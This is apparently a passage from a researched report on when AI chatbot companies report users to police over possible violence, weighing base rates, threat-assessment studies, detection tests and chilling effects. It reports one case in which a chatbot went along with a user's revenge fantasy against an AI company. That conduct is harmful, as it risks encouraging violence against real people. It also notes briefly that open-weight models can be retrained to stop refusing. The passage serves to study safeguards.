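The formula also explains why milder responses can have lower thresholds. Showing a helpline number to a harmless user has almost no downside, so it makes sense even when the probability of violence is tiny. A company needs much stronger evidence to refer a user if the police start by sending an armed team than if they start by quietly checking their records, because a wrong referral does more harm.

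OpenAI's rule requires a "credible" risk, but OpenAI has not specified how probable violence must be. One reviewer could take the word to mean a one-in-fifty chance, while another takes it to mean more likely than not. When OpenAI's employees reportedly disagreed about the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025, they may have disagreed about how dangerous she was, or only about how much danger justified calling the police.

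### How often attackers disclose their plans

*Threat assessment* means judging from what people do and say whether they are moving towards an attack on a particular target. It grew out of US Secret Service research on attacks against public figures. Researchers call it *leakage* when someone tells a third party that they intend to do harm.

*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) studied 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Drawing on diaries, court records, press coverage and other public sources, it found that 79 of them (46.5 per cent) had leaked their intentions beforehand. Of those 79, 35 had mentioned a shooting and 44 had talked about violence more generally.

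Earlier studies found higher rates, from 58 per cent of 115 public mass shooters to 87 per cent of the perpetrators of the 15 deadliest shootings. Investigators examine the deadliest attacks most thoroughly, which may explain part of the difference. If so, 46.5 per cent could be too low, since some leaks never become public.

Only about one in five of the 170 shooters had disclosed a specific plan for a shooting, so a rule that requires a specific threat could miss most attackers even if reviewers applied it perfectly. School shooters leaked much more often. Twelve of the 13 who attacked a primary or secondary school had told someone, although 13 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

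Leakage also limits a detector, which can't flag a plan that nobody typed. If only 46.5 per cent of the 800 planners in the example told the chatbot about their plans, the company would refer about 268 of them instead of 576. The share of referrals that were correct would drop to about 3 per cent.

People might tell a chatbot more than they tell friends. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites an experiment in which people talked to a virtual interviewer about their health. Those who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves. This may not hold for someone planning a murder, who has more to lose by disclosing it.

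*Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* uses a broader term, *leaking*, which also covers signs such as a fascination with earlier attacks or preparations for a new one. Chat logs probably contain more of these signs than outright announcements. A broader definition flags more attackers, but also many students, journalists and true crime fans.

### How many people who make threats act on them

Peterson and colleagues found that half of mass shooters leaked their plans, but they studied only people who had already killed, so their data can't show how many people who say such things become shooters. To find that out, a study would have to start with people who made threats and follow them.

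Lisa Warren, an Australian forensic psychologist, and her colleagues followed 613 people convicted in the state of Victoria of threatening to kill someone. Within ten years, 44 per cent had a conviction for further violence, and 19 people, or 3 per cent, had one for homicide.

That rate is high enough to show that some people who make threats mean them. It is probably far lower among users who vent to a chatbot, because many of them have threatened nobody directly, whereas the police and a court had already treated these threats as serious. A killing nine years after a threat would also not make the threat imminent under any company's definition.

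The absence of a threat is not very reassuring either. The Secret Service studied 83 people who had attacked or tried to attack prominent Americans and found that fewer than a tenth had directly threatened the target or told the police of a threat beforehand. A company that looks mainly for explicit threats would miss people like them, unless they revealed their preparations in some other way.

### How well trained assessors predict violence

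Forensic psychologists often use *structured professional judgement* to assess the risk of violence. The assessor works through a list of factors that research has linked to violence, such as earlier assaults and drug use, and then makes an overall judgement instead of adding up a score. One widely used list, the HCR-20, has 20 items.

Methods for assessing a person's risk of violence, such as the HCR-20, do better than chance, but not by enough to single out rare attackers. Researchers often test them by pairing someone who later became violent with someone who did not, and checking which of the two the assessor rated as more dangerous. Assessors using the HCR-20 typically pick the right person about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

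In 2012 Seena Fazel, a forensic psychiatrist at Oxford, and his colleagues reviewed studies of the HCR-20 and similar tools for assessing the risk of violence, covering nearly 25,000 people. In the typical study, 41 per cent of those rated a moderate or high risk went on to offend violently, compared with 9 per cent of those rated low risk. Many of these people were prisoners or psychiatric patients, among whom violence is far more common than among chatbot users. If assessors used the same tools on the general public, a much smaller share of those rated a moderate or high risk would go on to offend violently.

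Assessors also usually have records, and often an interview with the person. An AI company's reviewers have a chat log and whatever they can find online. OpenAI's "structured criteria" for serious cases may resemble such a list, but outsiders haven't seen the criteria and so can't test them.

Professionals can also miss a pattern when they judge each event separately. Peart and colleagues describe a British government analysis of domestic homicides. In six of the cases, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some, each police assessment had covered only the latest incident.

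They also cite figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had rated 88 per cent of them as being at low or no immediate risk when they last saw them. This may partly reflect the base rate rather than poor judgement. If staff correctly rate nearly all their patients as low risk, that group can still account for most of the deaths because it is so large. Likewise, reviewers who dismiss almost every flagged conversation will dismiss some by people who later kill, even if each decision was sensible.

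### How well AI systems spot danger

Software can read every message, which no human team can. But recent tests suggest that it has trouble recognising real violent intent and connecting hints that are far apart, which are the two tasks reviewers most need help with.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, tested whether an AI model could identify violent thoughts in real conversations. They collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, most of whom said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. A Google model labelled each message, with the three messages before it as context. It marked 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts about others. Two researchers read all 133 and confirmed 82, or 62 per cent. Of the 81 messages marked as expressing suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69, or 85 per cent.

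More than a third of the violence labels were wrong, even though the researchers had set a strict cut-off to avoid false alarms. They had also revised their instructions many times to help the model tell role play from sincere statements. These users were unusually troubled, so violent thoughts should have been easier to find than among ordinary users. The researchers checked only whether a message expressed a violent thought, not whether violence followed any of the 82 confirmed messages.

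Peart and colleagues studied scattered hints, though in conversations about distress and domestic abuse rather than plans to hurt others. With three mental health support workers from London, they wrote two versions of a chat in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and also makes five worrying remarks. The remarks all come in the 21st message in one version and are spread over the conversation in the other. The support workers set the minimum response they would expect in each case.

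GPT-5.5 met that standard in 59 per cent of conversations when the remarks came together and in only 3 per cent when they were spread out. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick fell to between 3 and 6 per cent. Anthropic's models did much better, with Claude Opus 5 falling from 97 to 87 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68 to 59 per cent. The support workers hardly changed their expectations, so weaker evidence does not fully explain the poor results.

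The test measured replies, so it could have missed warning signs that a model detected but didn't mention. It also left out companies' separate monitoring systems. Still, the results suggest that a company that tests its safeguards on single alarming messages could greatly overestimate how well they work when someone reveals a plan over weeks.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, short notes that a model writes about worrying things a user said earlier, so that ChatGPT can take them into account in later chats. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 16 per cent in long conversations about harming others, and by 52 per cent in tests that ran across several conversations.

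These improvements are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 52 per cent rise could take a model from 20 per cent safe responses to about 30, or from 60 to about 91. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries, which is mildly reassuring about false alarms but doesn't show how often they occur.

Research on suicide risk has a longer history, but it gives little reason to expect that conversations that precede violence will be easy to identify. In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson writes that she knows of no validated method for predicting self-harm that works at scale outside clinical settings. In one test she describes, a user mentioned wondering about death, and the chatbot treated the remark as a philosophical question.

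### Whether a chat reveals more than a search

A chat surely contains much more information than a search query, as Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, says. It can show who the user is angry with, whether he owns a gun and how his mood has changed. But these details help identify dangerous users only if they are more common among them than among harmless users.

In the example, the detector flags about one planner for every 1,100 harmless people. Suppose a detail, such as a recently bought rifle, is ten times as common in the planners' chats. When a reviewer sees that detail in a flagged chat, the odds that the person is a planner rise to about one to 110. Two more equally strong signs, perhaps a date and a named target, would raise the odds to about one to one. This is the best argument that context can solve the problem.

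Treating each added detail as further evidence of a real plan works only if the details are independent, and in fiction they are not. A novelist who gives her character a rifle will probably give him a target and a date too, because a story needs them. The three details together are then little more evidence of a real plan than the rifle alone. A long, detailed plot can look more dangerous than a real plan, which may appear in a conversation only as a few routine questions about opening hours.

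Role play raises the same difficulty, and the chatbot also writes half of the text. Moore and colleagues describe a user who wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge if he still wanted to. A reviewer of such a chat has to work out how much of the violent language came from the user himself and how much followed the chatbot's lead.

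Researchers who test chatbots are even harder to tell apart from real attackers because they try to sound like them, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate's team did. A good detector would flag their conversations too. The company can resolve some of these cases by asking the user, but a real attacker can claim to be a researcher.

Jokes are hard to recognize in text because a reviewer can't hear the tone of voice. The men in San Francisco and Namyangju may have been joking, as they said, but someone who meant it would tell the police the same. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, whose team includes people with law enforcement backgrounds, admitted that "we're not in the position to determine what's happening behind the keyboard."

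The most useful evidence is therefore often outside the chat, in records and relatives' accounts that do not depend on how vividly someone writes. This is a reason to let the police judge doubtful cases. But the police can check only the people a company reports to them, and most of those people may be harmless.

### What error rates the companies have disclosed

No major chatbot company appears to have published how often its violence referrals are wrong, or how many dangerous users its reviewers dismiss. OpenAI acknowledged in its April notice that automated systems may pick up signs of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance", but it gave no figures.

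The nearest thing to an error rate is in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which covers a free tool that other companies can use to screen text and images. OpenAI scored the tool on a measure that combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of relevant content it finds, where 1 is perfect. The tool scored 0.875 for violent content in general, 0.725 for advice on violent crime and 0.637 for threatening harassment, its lowest score across the 13 categories.

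A tool that recognises violence well but threats less well could flag crime novels and miss real threats. OpenAI ran these tests in September 2024 on public data, and it may use quite different systems to monitor ChatGPT. This type of score also falls when the content being sought is rarer, so the tool would probably do worse on ordinary conversations, where real threats are scarce. The tool also rates only what a text contains and does not predict what the writer will do.

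EU law requires online services to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions safeguards against errors and puts the figures in separate data files. Even good figures would mainly measure how well OpenAI enforces its content rules, not how well it identifies conversations that precede violence.

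Other companies do publish an accuracy figure. TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation was 99.2 per cent accurate in the first half of 2025. Such a figure can mislead when the danger is rare. In the example with 800 planners, a detector that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9999 per cent of users but would miss every planner.

A company would find it hard to measure how often its referrals to the police are wrong. If the police visit a man and he never hurts anybody, he may have been harmless all along, or the visit may have stopped him. Companies could more easily measure how consistent their reviewers are by giving the same conversations to two teams that do not see each other's decisions. Moore and colleagues similarly had three people label the same messages. The labelers' agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and all three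 were researchers who knew the definitions well.

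## Whether reporting prevents violence or silences people who need help

Companies can rarely tell whether a police visit stopped an attack, so the best evidence on the effects of reporting comes from elsewhere, mostly therapists, schools and the police. Reporting can prevent an attack, but once people know that conversations can be reported, some may stop talking to anyone who could calm them down.

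### What happened when therapists had to warn

American states adopted duties like the one in *Tarasoff*, the California ruling on therapists, at different times and in different forms, so researchers can compare homicide rates before and after. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5 per cent. If the estimate is right, laws meant to protect potential victims have caused hundreds of additional deaths a year.

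Edwards, an economist, explains his method in an earlier version of the study, part of his 2011 dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*. He sorted the states by whether they required therapists to warn, only allowed it, or had no such law, and took homicide rates for 1981 to 2003 from death certificates. In simplified form, his model is:

ln(h) = α × m + β × d + controls + state effect + year effect

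Here *h* is a state's homicide rate in a given year. The variable *m* is 1 if the state requires warnings and 0 if it doesn't, and *d* is 1 if the state only allows them and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect for national trends. The controls include unemployment, police spending, suicide rates and other crime. The coefficients measure the remaining change in a state's homicide rate associated with a change in its law. For mandatory laws, the coefficient α was about 0.05.

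Several checks support the result. The effect was about 7 percentage points larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers, which makes sense because a duty to warn usually requires an identifiable victim. Laws made by courts and by legislatures had similar effects. He also ran the model on car theft, larceny and robbery, which a duty to warn should not affect. Three of the 30 resulting estimates were significant at the 10 per cent level, about as many as chance would produce.

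The timing of the laws is a bigger worry. Edwards lists 22 states that adopted their rules between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was increasing killings in some cities much more than in others. He tried to control for this, but his figures on federal cocaine arrests began only in 1993, so he used drug-related deaths for the earlier years. Economists have since shown that this type of model can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and the law's effect grows over time. Edwards's estimates tended to grow after the first two years, though not by a statistically significant amount.

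The effect is also suspiciously large. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides in the United Kingdom. *Judgments of predictability, preventability and causation of mental health homicides in England* gives a similar figure, 11 per cent, for people with a mental disorder. If the American share were 10 per cent, killings by patients would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5 per cent. Edwards replies that the affected group is larger, since it includes people who avoided treatment because of the law. That is possible, but he had no data on who avoided treatment.

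No later study appears to have repeated or disputed his analysis. A single estimate with these problems is reason to take the danger seriously, but it is not a reliable measure of the danger's size.

Surveys of therapists fit Edwards's explanation. In a 1978 survey, a quarter of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In a 1993 survey, 60 per cent said patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Another survey found therapists 30 per cent more likely to commit patients to hospital against their will after *Tarasoff*. Edwards warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, since the duty exposed them to lawsuits.

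Edwards's results for states that allow therapists to warn but don't require it may be the most relevant to AI companies, because US law now treats the companies in much the same way. He found no significant effect in those states, and some of his estimates pointed to fewer killings, but they were all too imprecise to rule out harm. His results therefore count against a legal duty more than against voluntary referrals.

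The comparison also assumes that talking to a chatbot does some of the good that therapy does. A patient who stops confiding in a therapist loses treatment that might have prevented violence, while a chatbot user may lose very little, or may lose the only place where he ever talked about his anger. Nobody has measured whether talking to a chatbot makes people less likely to hurt others.

### What police do with a warning

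Guina, Dornfeld and Pinals surveyed police in Michigan in 2019 for *A 20-year follow-up survey of police officers' experience with Tarasoff warnings* (2022). Of the 88 officers who answered, 44 had received a warning from a clinician about a dangerous patient. Among those 44, 96 per cent had acted on it, for example by telling other officers or the potential victim, and 91 per cent had taken at least three such steps.

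That is encouraging, but Michigan has more than 17,000 officers, and the 88 who chose to answer may take warnings more seriously than most. Only 31 per cent of them said their station had a policy on such warnings. Fifty-six per cent said they would try to remove a gun if the patient might have one, but about half of those described no legal or practical way to do so. *Florida Law Enforcement Policies for and Experience With Tarasoff-Like Reporting* reports that, in a survey from the late 1990s, almost half of the stations had received a warning from a clinician within the past year, but only about a quarter had a policy for handling one. Police stations like these could easily receive reports from AI companies too.

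Authorities had been warned about some well-known killers before they killed. The campus police released Prosenjit Poddar, who then killed Tatiana Tarasoff. Guina and colleagues note that before James Holmes murdered 12 people in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012, his psychiatrist told police that he was dangerous and had thoughts of killing people. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI's tip line that Nikolas Cruz had guns and might attack a school. The FBI never passed the tip to its Miami office, and less than six weeks later he killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Warnings that work rarely make the news, so these cases don't show how often warnings fail.

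The US Secret Service studied 67 planned school attacks that somebody stopped in time. In 63 of them (94 per cent), the plotters had shared their plans with someone, according to *Report spotlights key common factor in foiled school shootings* (2021). One student told an assistant principal that three of his friends were planning an attack. He said he wanted to get them help if it was "all talk" and to stop them if it was not.

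The 94 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because authorities mostly foil the plots that someone tells them about. No one can know how many of the 67 attacks would have gone ahead, either. Still, some cases are hard to dismiss. Riedman's *Four ways school shootings are averted* describes a woman in Oklahoma who told a co-worker that she had bought an AR-15 and planned to attack the school that had expelled her. The co-worker called the police. If she had told only a chatbot, only the company running it could have made that call.

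*Assessing leakage-based mass shooting prevention* (2024) compared foiled and completed mass shootings in which the plotter had revealed something beforehand, and found that younger plotters were more likely to be stopped. This may be because parents, teachers and classmates see teenagers every day. An adult who lives alone has fewer people around to notice warning signs, so a company's report might be more useful in his case.

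There is often time to act on a warning. Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi (2026), in *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings*, studied 175 American mass shooters, all of whom had shown identifiable warning signs. Planning took about ten months on average in the cases where the researchers could establish its length. But 64 per cent of the shooters had previously had contact with the police, for violent or nonviolent behaviour, so a report from an AI company would in many cases have concerned someone the police had already met. Because the researchers selected for warning signs, these figures may not hold for all mass shooters.

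### What tip lines catch

School tip lines come closer to a working reporting system. Campus Safety's *See Something Say Something* cites a study of an anonymous tip line in North Carolina schools, which received more than 18,000 tips between 2019 and 2023. About 10 per cent mentioned gun violence. The nonprofit behind the tip line credits it with helping to stop six planned school attacks in the state over that period, or roughly one for every 300 of those tips.

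At that ratio most tips are wrong, but a school can look into many of them with little effort. A counsellor who already knows the student can talk to him the same morning. The person who sent the tip usually knows him too, and may have seen how he behaved when he made the threat. An AI company's reviewers don't know the user, and the officers they call may never have heard of him. A tip line with the same share of correct tips would do much more harm if every tip sent armed police to a house.

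The count of six attacks comes from an organisation that promotes the tip line, and there is no comparison group to show how many of those plots someone else would have reported anyway. The evidence supports the conclusion that early warnings sometimes stop attacks, especially when people close to the plotter can verify the warnings.

### What the police knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) already knew a good deal about Jesse Van Rootselaar before the Tumbler Ridge attack. Yet this is the case in which people most often assume that a referral to police would have saved lives. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit against OpenAI that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

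Police had visited the Tumbler Ridge shooter several times over her mental health and had sometimes taken her into custody for assessment, according to Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026). CTV News' *Here's what we know about the Tumbler Ridge shooter* confirms that they had apprehended her under the province's Mental Health Act. Two days after the attack, Global News (2026) reported that police had also taken guns from the family home "a couple of years ago" but returned them after someone successfully petitioned a court.

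Police might not have acted on a report from OpenAI in June 2025, because they had already assessed her and seen a court return the guns. But their earlier visits concerned her mental health, while OpenAI's staff had reportedly read messages about gun violence. Learning about those messages would have given officers a new reason to ask what guns were in the house, and something to show a judge.

In September 2026 the head of the RCMP was still withholding information about the guns used in the attack because the investigation was active, according to *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* (Bronskill, 2026). Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether clearing the home of guns would have disarmed the attacker. Chad Zummack, a retired RCMP officer, told CKPG Today for *A warning unheeded* (2026) that mistakes over seizures and court deadlines can lead police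 to return guns they should have kept. He was talking about police training, which better reports from AI companies would not fix.

It is therefore fair for the province to say "could have", but any stronger claim would be a guess. The province also has an interest in blaming OpenAI, since provincial courts and health services had dealt with her family.

### Guns, hospitals and the value of a visit

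After a warning, police often try to remove the person's guns or get the person into hospital. Researchers have measured both, with mixed results.

A *red flag law* lets a court order the temporary removal of guns from someone who appears dangerous. Florida passed one after the Parkland shooting. Psychiatric News (2024) describes a study that compared Florida with 19 states that had similarly permissive gun laws but no red flag law. Between 2017 and 2021, gun homicides rose from 4.51 to 5.28 per 100,000 people in Florida and from 4.50 to 6.85 in the comparison states. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that Florida's law was associated with an 11 per cent lower rate of gun homicide from 2019 to 2021.

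Florida made other changes at the same time, including to the minimum age for buying a rifle, so the red flag law may not explain all of the improvement. *Racial and ethnic differences in the effects of state firearm laws* summarises another study that found no significant effect of red flag laws on homicide, but that study left out so much data that its estimates may be biased. The evidence that these laws prevent suicide is stronger. Guina and colleagues cite an estimate that one life is saved for every 10 to 20 gun removals, probably mostly by preventing suicide. A referral that leads police to take a gun from someone who threatened others may therefore well save a life by preventing that person's suicide.

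Forced hospital care looks riskier. PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news outlet, reports on a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper about people whom doctors in the area had evaluated for involuntary hospitalisation. Some doctors admit more patients than others, so the researchers could compare similar patients who happened to see different doctors. Hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose in the following months. The researchers also found a large rise in charges for violent crime.

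These results apply only to borderline cases, in which one doctor would admit the patient and another wouldn't, as a quotation from the researchers in ISPS-US's *new research shows risks of coercive psychiatric treatment* (2025) makes clear. But a low threshold for referral would bring in many borderline cases, and the alert about the man in Strasbourg ended with him in hospital against his will.

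### How reports can overwhelm the police

The CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, is the largest system through which technology companies report their users. It received more than 36 million reports in 2023. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* is a 2024 study of the system by Shelby Grossman and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory, based on interviews with people at technology companies, police forces and child-protection groups.

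They found that police could not keep up with the number of reports and had trouble telling which to investigate first. An officer might receive two reports that each describe a user uploading one illegal image, with nothing to show that only one would lead to someone who is abusing a child at home. Companies often left out details that would have helped, or did not mark whether an employee had viewed the image. Without that mark, police may need a warrant to open the file. Some reports concerned images that people had shared as jokes or out of outrage.

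Reports of threats would almost certainly be harder to prioritize than reports of illegal images, because a threat proves less and can turn into an attack within hours. Poor reports would do similar damage in either system. Anthropic refused to show the San Francisco police what a user had written, which left officers with the kind of information gap that Grossman and colleagues describe.

OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in a quarter are spread over many police forces and do not overload them, but a legal duty to report, with fines for failing to do so, could change that. If companies referred one user in 10,000 each year, 800 million users would produce 80,000 reports a year, each about a possible killing. Reports about threats also have no equivalent of the CyberTipline's central office, which receives reports in a common format and sends them to the right police force. In the Namyangju case,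 eight days passed before police reached the user.

### Whether people say less when they expect to be reported

A *chilling effect* occurs when people say or look up less because they believe someone is watching. The best-known measurements come from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance.

In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. Monthly views fell from about 3 million just before the revelations to about 2.2 million within two months, and they had not recovered more than a year later. Reading these articles is legal, so most of the people who stayed away were presumably students and curious readers. Some of the drop may have another cause, because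 the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in these topics.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect in Google searches. They had people rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble, then tracked searches for those terms in 11 countries. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly 2 points on Google's 100-point index. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms, few of which would interest an intelligence agency. The drop in personal searches matters more for chatbots because it suggests that people who feel watched may avoid discussing private problems as well as topics related to violence.

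Both studies measured what people did after front-page news about government spying. A company's occasional referrals to police are much less dramatic, but they can lead to an officer visiting someone's home, which Wikipedia readers had little reason to expect. The effect on chatbot users could therefore be smaller or larger than the effect in these studies.

Studies of people seeking help are closer to a troubled user's situation. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber's 2020 study covered 66 therapy patients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy per cent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being put in hospital against their will. *It Would've Been So Beautiful* reports interviews with young survivors of sexual assault about laws that make professionals report such cases. Sixteen had sought no formal help partly because of mandatory reporting,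 and for nine it was a primary reason.

These people were in danger themselves and had harmed nobody, so the findings do not show that someone planning violence would react the same way. The findings do apply to users who write about both suicide and violence, as many troubled people do. A rule against reporting self-harm to the police can protect these users only if they know about it and believe it. In *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?*, Omary and Huddleston (2026) argue that fear of forced intervention already keeps many Americans from seeking mental health care, and that a chatbot is the most reliable support some of them have. They write for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most regulation of chatbots, and they do not estimate how many people would stay silent for fear of being referred.

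There is little direct evidence about chatbot users. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tran and others, which found that users' willingness to have chats shared with third parties depends on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. A police referral can't meet either condition, since a report without a name is nearly useless and few people consent to being reported. But the study measured what users find acceptable, not what they do, and people routinely keep using services even when they object to how companies use their data.

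No published study appears to have measured whether users write differently after learning that AI companies report people to the police. OpenAI could check whether conversations about anger or violence became rarer after its August 2025 notice, and Anthropic could check whether they did after the Florida arrest. A fall would be hard to interpret, because it might mean that lonely people had stopped confiding in the chatbot or, more desirably, that would-be attackers had stopped asking it for help.

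### Where users go instead

A user who fears a report, or has already lost an account, can go somewhere with less supervision. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that strict moderation of talk about suicide on social media has merely moved the conversations, often to places with less oversight and support. A 2025 study by New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cited in Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*, found that sympathisers of militant groups had moved to less regulated services such as Telegram as platforms tightened their moderation.

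Conversations are hardest to supervise when the model runs on the user's own computer. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the model's files, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can download and run it. The conversations never reach a company's server, so the company can't scan or review them. Users can also retrain such a model to stop refusing requests. A law that applies to chatbot companies would not cover these conversations, and someone careful enough to plan an attack for months could probably install an open-weight model.

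Many dangerous people are not that careful. Matthew Livelsberger, who blew up the Cybertruck in Las Vegas, apparently did not worry that his questions to ChatGPT would leave a record. Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account after her ban. OpenAI says she cut her use of it only months later, after complaining about a new version. There are no public figures on how many banned users switch to another company's chatbot, run a model on their own computer, or stop using chatbots.

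Research suggests that the effects are mixed when banned online communities move to other sites. In 2021 Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two Reddit communities, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of incels, that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both lost many of their active members and attracted fewer new ones. But the Trump supporters who moved wrote more hostile posts afterward, and the ban may have contributed to that. A chatbot user has no community to leave behind, so he loses much less by moving to another service than they did.

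Banning or reporting someone also affects what a company can learn next. Elliot Taylor, who founded the crisis service ThroughLine, told Reuters that when an AI shuts down a conversation in which someone has disclosed a crisis, "no one knows that happened" and the person may still have no support. If a company reports a user to the police and leaves the account open, it can see whether the threats continue, but it also keeps serving someone it considers dangerous enough to report.

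## Why no shared rule has formed

Nobody has measured how many attacks referrals prevent or how many users they silence, so the evidence doesn't favor any one threshold. An industry can still settle on a common rule without strong evidence if each company expects the others to follow it, but that has not happened with conversations about violence.

### Two companies and several possible thresholds

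The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of agreement in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had arranged neither and couldn't talk to each other. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Terminal, and nearly all chose noon. Any street corner would have worked if both people had picked it, but Grand Central stood out, especially to people from New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains arrived there. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*. A *focal norm* is a rule that everyone expects everyone else to follow, which gives each of them a reason to follow it too.

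Suppose two hypothetical chatbot companies, Alder and Birch, are each deciding when to call the police. Each can either report only imminent attacks or report any credible threat, even one with no date. If both use the same rule and Alder misses an attacker, it can say that Birch would have missed him too. If their rules differ, the company that reports less looks careless after an attack, and the one that reports more looks intrusive after a needless police visit. For illustration, let using the same rule be worth 2 points to each company and using different rules be worth 0.

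| Alder reports | Birch reports | Points if only blame matters (Alder, Birch) | Points if the companies can gain by differing (Alder, Birch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent attacks | Imminent attacks | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Any credible threat | Any credible threat | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Imminent attacks | Any credible threat | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Any credible threat | Imminent attacks | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If only blame matters, both outcomes where the companies use the same rule are stable, because a company that switched alone would drop from 2 points to 0. But the points don't favour one rule over the other. A third threshold would only add another stable outcome, and two companies choosing at random among the three would match only a third of the time.

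Unlike Schelling's strangers, AI companies can talk to each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, but it does not appear to have published a common threshold for calling the police. A company could also copy a competitor's rule, but OpenAI keeps its detailed criteria secret. Anthropic could therefore adopt OpenAI's words "imminent and credible" and still report quite different people from those OpenAI would report.

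The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act is probably the closest thing to a rule that companies could all settle on without coordinating, since every American company's lawyers know it. But it only defines when companies may disclose a conversation, which leaves open when they should.

Matching other companies' practices also protects a company less than the example implies. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every AI company reported only imminent attacks, a court could still find all of them careless.

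The last column of the table adds a reason for the companies to differ. Suppose that Alder markets itself on privacy, while Birch sells to schools that want a cautious supplier. Each now gets 3 points if Alder reports only imminent attacks and Birch reports any credible threat. Neither shared rule is stable any more, because Birch gains by reporting more if both report only imminent attacks, and Alder gains by reporting less if both report any credible threat. If each got 1 point instead of 3 for differing in this way, they would keep a shared rule once they had one.

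Some companies sell privacy. DuckDuckGo offers anonymous access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and promises never to spy on users' chats. If OpenAI flagged a message that arrived this way, it presumably wouldn't know who had written it. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, 39 per cent had no trust in large AI companies to protect their data, and 48 per cent had none in the US government. DuckDuckGo paid for the survey and benefits from these answers. But only 25 per cent knew that the authorities can subpoena AI chats, which suggests that privacy may not yet win many customers. People who don't know that are unlikely to choose a chatbot by its policy on calling the police.

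### What people tell pollsters

If most people clearly wanted the same threshold, companies could converge on it. Surveys so far haven't found one, partly because pollsters have asked about quite different things.

In September 2023, before chatbots and violence were in the news together, Verasight's *A slim majority say apps should monitor users* found Americans almost evenly divided. The polling company asked 2,000 adults whether "online services like websites and apps" ought to "monitor people's online behavior, and report crime to law enforcement". Fifty-one per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed, a difference too small to show which side had the majority. More people disagreed strongly (24 per cent) than agreed strongly (16 per cent). The question combined monitoring with reporting, so people who want companies to report the murder plots they come across, but not to watch everybody,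 had no good answer. It also covered all crime, from shoplifting to murder.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 300 American ChatGPT users. Each read 30 short scenarios in which somebody had shared the user's own ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate the sharing was from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied randomly in details such as who received the conversations, for what purpose, and whether the user had consented. The average rating was 37.6.

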